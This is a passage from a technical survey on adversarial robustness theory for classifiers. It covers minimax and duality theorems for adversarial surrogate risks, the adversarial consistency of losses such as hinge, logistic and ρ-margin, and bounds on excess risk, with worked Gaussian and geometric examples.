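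All of Kim and Kwon's positive results assume that the penalty is continuous and strictly convex in the displacement, grows faster than the distance, and meets a technical condition on its shape. These assumptions exclude the strict budget and both penalties that Pinot and colleagues use.

### Uniqueness and convergence under a smooth penalty

Under a strict budget, the optimal attack is usually not unique. In the Gaussian example, the attacker can rearrange positives far to the right of the threshold without affecting the risk, as long as positives remain more common than negatives there. Under a smooth penalty, such moves reduce the attacker's payoff. Kim and Kwon prove that the optimal attack is then unique for any number of classes if every class has a density and connected support, meaning its data don't fall into separate regions.

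For two classes, the robust classifier is also unique, except possibly where there are no data, if the same assumptions hold and the optimal transport plan leaves some of the data unpaired. If the plan pairs all the data, the defender may be able to raise the guaranteed score on one class by a constant and lower it on the other by the same constant without changing the total. Kim and Kwon don't prove uniqueness for three or more classes.

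In this game, the optimal classifier's probabilities vary continuously with the input, so unless the classifier is constant, it answers at random for some inputs, even with two classes. This is consistent with the result of Pinot and colleagues that randomness can help against a penalized attacker.

As the sample distribution approaches the true one, some subsequence of the equilibria estimated from samples also converges to an equilibrium for the true distribution, with the classifiers converging at every point. This result requires only the smooth penalty and holds for any number of classes. If the true equilibrium is unique, every subsequence has the same limit, so the whole sequence converges.

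Kim and Kwon then prove two central limit theorems on how much the estimated optimal risk varies from sample to sample. Let g(x, y) be the score that the optimal classifier guarantees at a labeled point, counting the attacker's cost in the defender's favor. For a large sample of size n, the estimated risk is approximately Gaussian around its own average, with standard deviation σ/√n, where σ² is the variance of g over the data. This result requires g to be unique, which Kim and Kwon prove only for two classes, under the conditions above. Since g lies between 0 and 1, σ is at most 1/2, so with 10,000 samples the standard deviation of the estimated risk is at most about 0.005.

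But the estimates can be lower on average than the true optimal risk, and never higher, because the best classifier for any sample does at least as well on that sample as the classifier that is best for the true distribution. A large sample can therefore give an estimate that is precise but still too low. Dai and colleagues found that the optimal risk on MNIST rose with sample size under a strict budget, which also fits this bias.

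The other central limit theorem avoids this bias by adding random noise, such as Gaussian noise, to the data. The estimated risk of the noisy data is then approximately Gaussian around its true value. The theorem assumes that g is unique for the noisy distribution, that extreme inputs are rare, and that the noise has a sufficiently smooth density. It allows confidence intervals for the optimal risk of the noisy distribution, rather than the original one.

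Kim and Kwon also bound how far the classifier that is optimal for a sample of n points falls short of the true optimum. If the data have a finite third moment, the average shortfall is at most a constant times n^(−1/d) in d ≥ 3 dimensions. Halving this bound takes 2ᵈ times as many samples. That is infeasible for MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, so the bound is of little use for images unless the data vary in far fewer dimensions.

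## Minimax theorems for surrogate losses

Kim and Kwon change the attacker's cost to make the optimum better behaved. Developers who train classifiers instead replace the 0–1 loss with a surrogate loss that is easier to optimize. A small change in a network's weights usually changes none of its predicted labels on the training data, so the derivative of the 0–1 loss is zero wherever it exists, and gradient descent cannot update the weights. Minimizing the number of training errors is also NP-hard in general, even without an attacker.

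With two classes, labeled +1 and −1, the classifier computes a score f(x) and answers "positive" if the score is above 0 and "negative" otherwise. The margin y·f(x) is the score multiplied by the true label, so a large positive margin means a confident correct answer. A surrogate loss has the form φ(y·f(x)), where φ never increases as the margin grows. Under attack, the defender minimizes the adversarial surrogate risk:

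Rφ(f) = E[ sup over x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε of φ(y·f(x′)) ]

This is again a zero-sum game, with the expected surrogate loss in place of the error rate.

### Convex losses and convex sets of parameters

With a surrogate loss, the defender does not need to mix classifiers if the permitted parameters θ form a convex set and the loss at every labeled point is a convex function of θ. The defender can replace any mixture with the single classifier whose parameter is the mixture's average. By convexity, this classifier's loss at any perturbed point is at most the mixture's expected loss there, so its adversarial risk is no higher. Since there is no duality gap when mixtures are allowed, there is also none when the defender is limited to single classifiers. Meunier and colleagues derive this result directly from Fan's theorem.

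The three-point example, where the scores of f₁ and f₂ average to −1/2 everywhere, shows the effect with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin).

| Defender | Adversarial hinge risk | Adversarial 0–1 risk |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ or f₂ alone | 2 | 1 |
| Even mixture | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Average score | 1 | 0.5 |

Averaging the classifiers' scores never gives a higher hinge loss than randomizing among them, but it can give a higher 0–1 loss, as Dbouk and Shanbhag's example of a deterministic ensemble shows.

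The theorem covers few realistic classifiers. It assumes a bounded loss, but a convex function that is bounded on all of ℝⁿ is constant, so the weights must stay in a bounded set. Neural networks fail the convexity condition even with a convex φ. For example, in a two-weight network that computes w₂ · tanh(w₁x), the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) give the same function, with a logistic loss of 0.383 on a positive example at x = 1. Their midpoint (0, 0) gives a score of 0 everywhere and a loss of 0.693, while convexity would require a loss of at most 0.383.

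The 0–1 loss isn't convex even in the score. For a positive example, scores of 1 and −3 have losses of 0 and 1, so convexity would require a loss of at most 1/2 at their midpoint, −1, but the loss there is 1. Meunier and colleagues add that no convex loss is a fully reliable substitute for the 0–1 loss under attack, which further limits the theorem's use.

### The dual problem when every function is allowed

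*Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2022) avoids the problem with parameters by letting the defender use any Borel measurable function f on ℝᵈ. The loss φ only has to be nonnegative, nonincreasing and lower semicontinuous, and approach 0 as the margin grows. It doesn't have to be convex.

Let P₁ and P₀ be the parts of the data with positive and negative labels. The attacker may replace them with any P₁′ and P₀′ obtained through couplings that move mass by at most ε. These are the attacks in Aε(P), written separately for each class. Frank and Niles-Weed prove that, for every Borel function f, even a discontinuous one, Rφ(f) is the supremum of the expected loss over these attacks, although there may be no attack that attains it.

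Now fix an attack, and let η(x) be the probability that an attacked point found at x is positive. The conditional risk of giving it the score α, and the lowest conditional risk, are

C(η, α) = η φ(α) + (1 − η) φ(−α) and C*(η) = inf over α of C(η, α).

For the 0–1 loss, C*(η) is min(η, 1 − η), the share of the rarer class. The table gives C*(η) for four surrogate losses. The ρ-margin loss, for some ρ > 0, is 1 for negative margins, falls linearly to 0 at a margin of ρ, and stays at 0 for larger margins.

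| Loss | φ(α) | A best score | C*(η) | C*(1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + exp(−α)) | log(η/(1 − η)) | −η log η − (1 − η) log(1 − η) | log 2 ≈ 0.693 |
| Exponential | exp(−α) | ½ log(η/(1 − η)) | 2√(η(1 − η)) | 1 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − α) | 1 if η > 1/2, otherwise −1 | 2 min(η, 1 − η) | 1 |
| ρ-margin | min(1, max(0, 1 − α/ρ)) | ρ if η > 1/2, otherwise −ρ | min(η, 1 − η) | 1/2 |

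A defender who knows the attack can choose the best score at each point x separately, so the lowest risk against that attack is the average of C*(η(x)) over the attacked data. The dual problem is to find the attack that maximizes this average. C* is concave, because it is an infimum of functions linear in η, and symmetric around 1/2, so it is largest at 1/2. The attacker therefore tries to make the two classes equally common at each point where the budget allows.

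The strong duality theorem of Frank and Niles-Weed states that

inf over f of Rφ(f) = max over P₀′ and P₁′ of E′[ C*(η(x)) ],

where E′ is the average over the attacked data. Neither class needs a density, which Pydi and Jog's theorem for the 0–1 loss required.

Since φ may be non-convex, Fan's theorem doesn't apply directly. The proof first gives the defender more freedom. A score at x matters only through two numbers, the loss φ(f(x)) on a positive and the loss φ(−f(x)) on a negative. Frank and Niles-Weed let the defender choose any nonnegative pair h₁(x), h₀(x) that satisfies

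η h₁(x) + (1 − η) h₀(x) ≥ C*(η) for every η between 0 and 1.

These pairs form a convex set, so a standard duality theorem for convex problems gives the formula. The rest of the proof shows that some function f does as well as the best pair.

For example, the ρ-margin loss allows the pair (1/2, 1/2), which no single score attains but a fair coin toss between ρ and −ρ attains in expectation. The theorem therefore implies that a defender gains nothing by drawing the score at random. This also follows from the dual problem, because against the optimal attack, the expected loss of a random score at x is an average of values C(η, α), none of which is below C*(η). This is the surrogate version of the result that randomness is unnecessary in two-class problems.

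### Infinite scores and the existence of an optimum

An optimal attack always exists, and so does an optimal f if infinite scores are allowed. Suppose a positive and a negative point are more than 2ε apart. A defender who assigns scores of t near the positive point and −t near the negative point has a logistic risk of log(1 + exp(−t)), which is 0.0067 at t = 5 and 0.000045 at t = 10. The infimum is 0, but only scores of +∞ and −∞ attain it. Finite scores are enough for the hinge and ρ-margin losses in this example, since these losses reach 0 at margins of 1 and ρ.

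Allowing infinite scores doesn't change the value of the game. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023) prove in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* that functions with only finite scores can come arbitrarily close to the same infimum.

An optimal attack determines η, and hence the best scores for η(x), only where it puts mass. The attacker could respond by moving points elsewhere, so an optimal f needs suitable scores there too. Frank and Niles-Weed therefore construct a function η̂ that agrees with η on the attacked data and has a suitable value at every other place within reach. They obtain it from the exponential loss, whose best score is unique for each η. The same η̂ works for every φ. Setting f(x) to the lowest of the best scores for η̂(x) gives an optimal f.

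### Complementary slackness as an equilibrium

A function f* and an attack (P₀*, P₁*) are both optimal exactly when they meet two conditions:

- The average of φ(f*) over P₁* equals the average over P₁ of its supremum within distance ε, and the same holds for φ(−f*) with P₀* and P₀. The attack is therefore a best response to f*.
- At almost every attacked point, f*(x) minimizes C(η*(x), α) over α, where η* is the probability of a positive label under the attack. So f* is a best response to the attack.

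These are the complementary slackness conditions from optimization theory. Together they mean that the pair is a Nash equilibrium in which the defender's strategy is a single function.

In the Gaussian example with ε = 0.5, the inward shift moves the means to ±0.5. The probability of a positive label at x is then 1/(1 + exp(−x)), so the best logistic score is f*(x) = x. This score increases from left to right, so the attacker does best by moving every positive 0.5 to the left and every negative 0.5 to the right, which is the same shift. Both conditions hold. They also hold for the other three losses:

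| Loss | Optimal score at x | Value of the game |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | x | 0.582 |
| Exponential | x/2 | 0.882 |
| Hinge | 1 if x > 0, otherwise −1 | 0.617 |
| ρ-margin | ρ if x > 0, otherwise −ρ | 0.309 |

Every optimal attack is a best response to every optimal f, because equilibrium strategies in a zero-sum game are interchangeable. Frank and Niles-Weed suggest that this could explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If two networks have nearly the lowest adversarial surrogate risk, the same attack should work on both. The theorem doesn't cover the ordinary networks on which transfer attacks work best, since these are far from optimal under attack. Frank and Niles-Weed also leave open how to compute the optimal attack.

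### Two points that the attacker can merge

Suppose the data consist of one positive and one negative point, equally likely and at most 2ε apart. The attacker can move both to their midpoint, where η = 1/2, so no score has a risk below C*(1/2). The defender can guarantee this risk by using a constant score that is optimal for η = 1/2, since moving points then has no effect. The value of the game is therefore C*(1/2), which is log 2 for the logistic loss and 1/2 for the ρ-margin loss.

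At equilibrium under the ρ-margin loss, the defender picks one label and assigns its score, ρ or −ρ, everywhere. Under the logistic loss, every optimal f equals 0 wherever both points can reach. A score of 0 favors neither label, so the 0–1 risk depends on the rule for ties. If a score of 0 means "negative", the classifier errs only on the positive point and has the optimal 0–1 risk of 1/2. If ties count as errors, its risk is 1.

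### What carries over to the 0–1 game

With a fixed rule for ties, any equilibrium of the logistic game becomes an equilibrium of the 0–1 game when the classifier's scores are thresholded at 0. Because the logistic loss is strictly decreasing, an optimal attack moves each positive to a point with the lowest score within reach. That score is 0 or below if any reachable score is, so the attack causes a classification error whenever one is possible. The same reasoning applies to negatives. The best logistic score has the same sign as the more likely label, so the thresholded classifier is a best response to the attack.

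*On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error* (Li and Telgarsky, 2023) reaches the same conclusion about the classifier for convex losses with a continuous derivative. If m is the lowest score the attacker can give a positive example, the example's loss under attack is φ(m). This equals the integral of −φ′(t) over all t above m, which are the thresholds the attacker can push the score below. The adversarial surrogate risk is therefore an integral of 0–1 risks over all thresholds, in which errors on positives have weight −φ′(t) and errors on negatives have weight −φ′(−t). The paper shows that one function can be optimal at every threshold, which also gives a separate proof that an optimal f exists. At t = 0 the two weights are equal, so an exact minimizer of the surrogate risk, with threshold 0, has the lowest 0–1 adversarial risk.

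Frank (2025) states in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* that an optimal attack in the surrogate game is always optimal in the 0–1 game. The statement needs an exception for losses such as φ = 0, for which every attack is optimal, but it holds for all four losses in the table. The converse fails in the Gaussian example, where the 0–1 game has many optimal attacks but an optimal attack in the logistic game must move every point the full 0.5.

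The two games generally have different values, so a logistic value of 0.693 doesn't mean that 69% of the answers are wrong. The logistic C*(η) is at least 2 log 2 · min(η, 1 − η), so the lowest 0–1 adversarial risk is at most the logistic value divided by 1.386. This bound is exact for the two merged points, but in the Gaussian example it gives 0.42, while the true value is 0.309. The ρ-margin loss has the same C* as the 0–1 loss, so its game has the same value as the 0–1 game for every data distribution.

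An equilibrium also doesn't guarantee anything about the nearly optimal functions that training produces. With the two merged points, a function that scores 0.01 at one shared place and −0.01 everywhere else has a logistic risk of 0.698, close to the optimal 0.693, but the attacker can make it misclassify both points. A loss that rules out such cases is called adversarially consistent.

### More than two classes

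*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* extends the duality to any number of classes and to convex losses such as cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the true label. For finite data, the defender's problem differs from the linear program of Dai and colleagues only in its objective, which is Σ pᵢ log qᵢ instead of Σ pᵢqᵢ.

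In the triangle with ε = 1, the optimum is again qᵢ = 1/2 at every corner, and the lowest cross-entropy risk is log 2. This risk rises to log 3 once the attacker can bring all three points together. The defender doesn't need to randomize in either case, because the loss is convex in the reported probabilities, but does need to when the classifier has to name a label. At ε = 1, drawing the label from the reported probabilities attains the optimal 0–1 risk, which no deterministic rule can attain.

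Drawing a label from the probabilities that minimize cross-entropy doesn't always minimize classification error. Suppose two points of different classes have shares of 0.6 and 0.4, and the attacker can merge them. The best cross-entropy probabilities are then 0.6 and 0.4. A label drawn from them is wrong 48% of the time, while always predicting the more common class is wrong 40% of the time.

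## Which surrogate losses lead to the best robust classifier

Training never reaches the exact minimum of a surrogate risk. At best, it produces functions f₁, f₂, … whose risks approach the minimum. A surrogate loss φ is adversarially consistent if every such sequence also approaches the lowest 0–1 adversarial risk, whatever the data distribution. With a star for the lowest value over all measurable functions, this means that

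Rφ(fₙ) → Rφ* implies Rε(fₙ) → Rε*.

### From single points to whole distributions

Calibration is consistency for data at a single point. Suppose all the data lie at x and are positive with probability η. The loss φ is calibrated if, for every x and η, functions that approach the lowest surrogate risk on these data also approach the lowest 0–1 risk. Consistency implies calibration, since data at a single point are a special case.

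Without an attacker, calibration also implies consistency, provided the defender may use any measurable function. The surrogate risk is then the average of the conditional risk C(η(x), f(x)), and the defender can choose the score at each input without affecting any other input. A function with nearly the lowest average must have a nearly optimal score at almost every input, and calibration ensures that nearly optimal scores give nearly optimal labels. In this setting, a convex loss is calibrated exactly when its derivative at 0 exists and is negative. The hinge, logistic and exponential losses meet this condition.

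With an attacker, the loss at x depends on the scores throughout the ball of radius ε around x. These balls overlap, so the defender can't choose scores for one data point without changing the loss at others. Calibration is still necessary for consistency, but it is no longer enough.

### A counterexample for convex losses

Convex losses fail even the weaker test. *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2022) proved this with an example where all the data lie at one point, and Frank and Niles-Weed extended the example to data spread over a ball.

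The positive and negative classes are equally likely, and both are uniform on the same ball of radius R. The attacker's budget is ε = 2R, so it can move any data point to any other. Because the two classes have identical distributions, the lowest possible risk is 1/2, which a constant classifier attains. For a convex φ, the average of φ(α) and φ(−α) is at least φ(0), so the lowest surrogate risk is φ(0), which a score of 0 everywhere attains.

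Now let fₙ have a score of 1/n at the center of the ball and −1/n everywhere else. The attacker moves the negatives to the center and the positives anywhere else. Every point then has a margin of −1/n, so fₙ misclassifies all of them, but its surrogate risk is φ(−1/n), which approaches φ(0). These are the values for the logistic loss, with a score of 0 meaning "negative":

| Function | Adversarial logistic risk | Adversarial 0–1 risk |
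|---|---|---|
| f₁₀ | 0.7444 | 1 |
| f₁₀₀ | 0.6982 | 1 |
| f₁₀₀₀ | 0.6936 | 1 |
| score 0 everywhere | 0.6931 | 1/2 |

The limit of the sequence is optimal for both risks, but no function in the sequence comes close to the optimal 0–1 risk. Checking exact minimizers is enough to establish consistency in ordinary classification, but it does not detect this failure in adversarial classification.

The same problem arises without the isolated point at the center. It affects any function, even a continuous one, whose scores stay within 1/n of 0 and change sign somewhere in the ball. Without an attacker, these sign changes would be harmless here because each label is right half the time.

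### Linear classifiers

Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, studied classifiers with the score wᵀx, where w has length 1, against an attacker who can move each point a Euclidean distance of up to ε. The best attack moves each point straight toward the boundary, which lowers its margin by ε. The classifier therefore errs under attack exactly when the original margin is at most ε.

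Suppose both labels are equally likely at x. If the score α at x lies between −ε and ε, the attacker can cause an error for either label, and the risk is 1. Outside this band, the risk is 1/2. A calibrated loss φ must therefore make φ(α) + φ(−α) larger inside the band than outside it. For a convex φ, this sum is smallest at α = 0, in the middle of the band, so no convex loss is calibrated for linear classifiers.

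Some nonconvex losses are. For inputs of length at most 1, Bao and colleagues consider bounded, continuous, nonincreasing losses that meet a condition on their shape. Such a loss is calibrated exactly when

φ(ε) + φ(−ε) > φ(α) + φ(−α) for every α above ε and up to 1.

The sigmoid loss, φ(α) = 1/(1 + exp(α)), fails the condition because φ(α) + φ(−α) equals 1 for every α. Shifting the loss to the right by some τ > 0 gives 1/(1 + exp(α − τ)), which meets the condition because the sum is now largest at α = 0. For τ = 1, the sum is 1.46 at α = 0, 1.44 at α = 0.5 and 1.38 at α = 1. In one example with a perturbation budget of 0.1, the best linear classifier under a calibrated loss left 1.2% of the data close enough to the decision boundary for the adversary to move across it, compared with 10.4% for the best one under a shifted hinge loss.

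The published version of Bao and colleagues' paper stated that calibration implies consistency. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues disproved this in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021), and Bao and colleagues withdrew the statement in a corrigendum. Awasthi and colleagues proved that no continuous loss that depends only on the margin is consistent for this family of linear classifiers, even if it is calibrated.

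One of their experiments shows how a calibrated loss can fail. The data are spread evenly around the unit circle, and ε is about 0.707. The right half of the circle is positive and the lower left quarter is negative. The upper left quarter is noisy, with a negative label three quarters of the time. For any direction of w, half of the circle lies in the band within ε of the boundary, so the attacker can force a risk of at least 1/2. The best classifier has w at 45 degrees. This puts the noisy quarter inside the band, where the classifier fails anyway, and leaves no errors outside it.

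Awasthi and colleagues minimized four surrogate losses on these data, two of them calibrated. All four gave a direction of about 8 degrees and a risk of about 0.526. At that angle, part of the noisy quarter lies outside the band, and the classifier mislabels a quarter of that part. Fitting the noisy points still lowers the surrogate losses, although the best robust classifier does not fit them.

The same four losses also failed in an experiment where some linear classifier had zero adversarial risk. Minimizing them gave adversarial risks between 0.070 and 0.078, while minimizing a ρ-margin loss with a suitable ρ gave zero. Awasthi and colleagues proved that a calibrated loss is consistent when the lowest adversarial risk in the family is zero and some classifier in the family attains the lowest surrogate risk of any function. The four losses did not meet the second condition.

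These papers also differ from others in how they treat ties, which are scores of exactly 0. Awasthi and colleagues count a tie as an error for both labels. Meunier and colleagues object that convex losses fail under this convention even without an attacker. If a point is equally likely to be positive or negative, a score of 0 minimizes every convex loss but always counts as an error. They therefore assign a score of 0 to one of the labels, and convex losses still fail under attack with this change.

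### The criterion when every function is allowed

Meunier and colleagues studied a defender who can use any measurable function. They found that a loss φ is calibrated against an attacker only if it is calibrated without one and α = 0 does not minimize φ(α) + φ(−α). These two conditions are also sufficient if φ never increases and is strictly decreasing near 0. They exclude all convex losses and the ordinary sigmoid but allow the shifted sigmoid.

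Meunier and colleagues could not prove that the shifted losses are consistent. They showed only that a sequence of classifiers approaching the lowest surrogate risk also approaches the lowest error rate against a fixed optimal attack, but the attacker might still do better by switching to another attack.

Frank and Niles-Weed closed this gap. They keep the assumptions of their duality theorem and also require φ to be continuous. Such a loss is adversarially consistent if and only if

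C*(1/2) < φ(0),

where C*(1/2) is the lowest expected loss at a point whose two labels are equally likely. In other words, a score of 0 must be strictly worse than the best score at such a point.

| Loss | φ(0) | C*(1/2) | Adversarially consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | no |
| Logistic | 0.693 | 0.693 | no |
| Sigmoid | 0.5 | 0.5 | no |
| Sigmoid shifted by τ = 1 | 0.731 | 0.5 | yes |
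| ρ-margin | 1 | 0.5 | yes |

C*(1/2) is at most φ(0), and if the two are equal, the counterexample applies. If C*(1/2) is smaller, φ(c) lies strictly between them for some c > 0. At any score between −c and c, both labels have a loss of at least φ(c), so the conditional risk is at least φ(c) for every η. The lowest conditional risk is at most C*(1/2), so the risk at these scores exceeds it by at least φ(c) − C*(1/2), a fixed positive amount.

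The proof then fixes an optimal attack in the surrogate game. By strong duality, a sequence fₙ that approaches the lowest surrogate risk has two properties:

- Its risk against this attack approaches the lowest possible. The share of attacked data with scores between −c and c therefore goes to zero, and the labels become optimal against the attack.
- The attack comes ever closer to being a best response to fₙ.

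Suppose the attack leaves a positive example at a point with a score above c, although the attacker could move it to a point with a score of 0 or below. That move would raise the example's loss from at most φ(c) to at least φ(0). Because the attack is nearly a best response, this can happen for only a vanishing share of the data. The same argument applies to negative examples. In the limit, the attacker therefore can't cause more errors by switching to another attack, and the adversarial risk approaches its optimum.

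The ρ-margin loss detects the failure in the counterexample. Each fₙ has a ρ-margin risk of 1, while a constant score of ρ has a risk of 1/2, so the sequence doesn't approach the minimum. More generally, Frank and Niles-Weed prove that

Rε(f) − Rε* ≤ Rφ(f) − Rφ*

for the ρ-margin loss and every f. The two optimal risks are equal because C* is the same for both losses, and the ρ-margin loss is never below the 0–1 loss. A function within 0.02 of the lowest ρ-margin risk is therefore within 0.02 of the lowest adversarial risk.

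This doesn't contradict the theorem of Awasthi and colleagues, which covers only linear classifiers. A practical disadvantage of the ρ-margin loss is that it is flat for negative margins, so examples that the attack pushes across the boundary contribute nothing to the gradient.

### When convex losses are consistent

The counterexample depends on an exact tie between the classes. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* shows that when a data distribution has a density, a convex loss that is consistent without an attacker is adversarially consistent for that distribution if and only if the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy.

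Uniqueness here means that for any two optimal positive regions A₁ and A₂, every region that contains A₁ ∩ A₂ and lies inside A₁ ∪ A₂ is also optimal. In the counterexample, the empty region and the whole space are both optimal. The region that contains only the center lies between them but has a risk of 1, so uniqueness fails.

*A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* gives an equivalent test that is often easier to apply. Uniqueness holds exactly when some optimal attack in the 0–1 game puts no mass where the two labels are equally likely.

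In the Gaussian example with means ±1 and ε = 0.5, the two labels are equally likely after the inward shift only at 0. That point has probability zero, so the logistic loss is consistent for these data. When ε is 1 or more, the attacker can make the two classes identical, so the best robust classifier is no longer unique and the logistic loss is not consistent.

Even this failure requires the classes to be equally common. If 60% of the data are positive, the same attack makes the probability of a positive label 60% at every point. The attack is optimal because no classifier can have a risk below 0.4 against it, and always predicting "positive" has a risk of 0.4 against any attack. Since the two labels are not equally likely at any point, the logistic loss is consistent in this case.

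Frank describes the failures as atypical because they require an attack that balances the classes exactly on a region with positive probability, and a small change in the class shares can remove the tie. But no one has proved how rare such ties are. For one known distribution, uniqueness fails at every ε > 0, although the best classifier without an attacker is unique. The general conditions for uniqueness are unknown.

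### How fast the adversarial risk falls

Consistency concerns the limit as the surrogate risk approaches its minimum, but training stops before reaching that minimum. A surrogate risk bound gives the maximum distance the 0–1 risk can then be from its own minimum.

Frank (2025) proves a linear bound for attacks that stay away from ties. Suppose that under some optimal attack in the surrogate game, the probability of a positive label differs from 1/2 by at least α at almost every attacked point. This is Massart's noise condition, applied to the attacked data. If C*(1/2 − α) < φ(0), then

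Rε(f) − Rε* ≤ (3 + √5)/2 · [Rφ(f) − Rφ*] / [φ(0) − C*(1/2 − α)].

For an adversarially consistent loss, α can be 0, so the bound holds for every distribution. For convex losses, the bound gets weaker as α shrinks. The table gives the factor that multiplies the excess surrogate risk.

| α | Hinge | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5.2 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 13 | 130 |
| 0 | no bound | no bound |

The constant (3 + √5)/2 ≈ 2.62 comes from splitting the examples that f classifies correctly under the fixed attack but gets wrong somewhere else within reach, according to how far their score under the fixed attack is from 0. If the score is far from 0, moving the example to where f gets it wrong raises its loss substantially. If the score is close to 0, the example's conditional risk is already well above the minimum. Choosing the cutoff that balances these two cases gives the constant.

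It can be hard to tell whether the attacked data meet Massart's condition. Frank gives an example in which they do. The data lie on two intervals more than 2ε apart, with a 25% chance of a positive label on the left and 75% on the right. The attacker gains nothing by moving points, so α = 0.25. Other distributions meet the condition before the attack but not after it.

When the lowest adversarial risk is zero, the bound is simpler. Every error under attack has a surrogate loss of at least φ(0), and the lowest surrogate risk is also zero, so

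Rε(f) ≤ Rφ(f) / φ(0).

For the logistic loss, an adversarial surrogate risk of 0.1 therefore means that the attacker can fool the classifier on at most 14.4% of the data.

Frank's third bound covers convex losses whenever the classifier is unique up to degeneracy. The bound depends on how much of the attacked data has label probabilities close to 1/2. In the Gaussian example, some of the attacked data always has label probabilities close to 1/2, so Massart's condition fails and only this bound applies.

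The bound is very weak in practice. For two equally common Gaussians with standard deviation 1, means 1.4 apart and ε = 0.5, Frank's formulas guarantee an adversarial risk within 0.1 of the optimum only if the excess logistic risk is below about 4 · 10⁻¹⁴. Without an attacker, the standard bound requires only 0.005. Some of this difference may come from the proof, since Frank leaves open whether the bounds can be improved.

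### More than two classes

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training networks, equals the logistic loss when there are two classes. The counterexample extends to any number of classes K. If all K classes have the same distribution and the attacker can move any point to any other, the lowest cross-entropy risk is log K, which a classifier attains by giving every class equal probability. A classifier can get arbitrarily close to this risk while slightly favoring one label at some points and a different label at others. The attacker can then make it misclassify every point, whereas a constant classifier misclassifies only a fraction 1 − 1/K of them.

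The criterion C*(1/2) < φ(0) applies only to two-class problems. For more classes, *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) proves H-consistency bounds, which compare a classifier with the best one in a given family H. It introduces "smooth adversarial comp-sum losses", which are adversarial versions of a group of losses that includes cross-entropy. The resulting training methods minimize one of these losses plus a regularization term.

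Bounds of this kind don't automatically imply consistency, because they include a term for the difference between the lowest risk in the family and the average of the lowest risks at each point separately. If the attacker can merge two equally common points of different classes, the lowest 0–1 risk is 1/2, but it is 0 for either point alone, so the extra term is 1/2 and doesn't shrink as training continues.

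### Adversarial training with cross-entropy

Awasthi and colleagues suggest that the lack of a well-founded surrogate loss may explain why networks are so much less accurate under attack than on unperturbed data. The failure of consistency over all functions is unlikely to explain this gap for image data at the usual budgets. Dai and colleagues found an optimal risk of 0 on the CIFAR-10 training images at these budgets, and when the optimal risk is 0, a cross-entropy risk near its minimum guarantees few errors, since the true label has a probability of at most 1/2 whenever the classifier is wrong. Every error therefore has a cross-entropy of at least log 2, for any number of classes.

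Dai and colleagues' network for planes, birds and ships had an adversarial risk of about 0.6. Its adversarial cross-entropy must therefore have been at least 0.6 · log 2 ≈ 0.42, far above the lowest surrogate risk that any function could reach.

The choice of loss could still matter for a limited family of networks. If no network in the family comes close to the lowest possible cross-entropy, the network with the lowest cross-entropy in the family may not be the most robust, as with the linear classifiers on the unit circle.

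If a two-class problem has ties, the defender can keep the logistic loss and adjust the decision threshold. In the counterexample with scores of 0.01 and −0.01, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.02 gives a constant classifier, which is optimal. Li and Telgarsky's integral of 0–1 risks over all thresholds shows why this helps in general.

Suppose the logistic risk is within δ of its minimum. Because one function is optimal at every threshold, this excess is the total of the excesses at each threshold, and their average between −a and a is at most δ/(2a). The weights on the two types of error differ from 1/2 by at most a/4 in that interval, so some threshold between −a and a has an adversarial risk within a + δ/a of the optimum. With a = √δ, this gap is at most 2√δ for any data distribution. For example, an excess logistic risk of 0.0025 guarantees a gap of at most 0.1. The defender has to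 estimate the adversarial risk at several candidate thresholds to find that one, which requires a strong attack.
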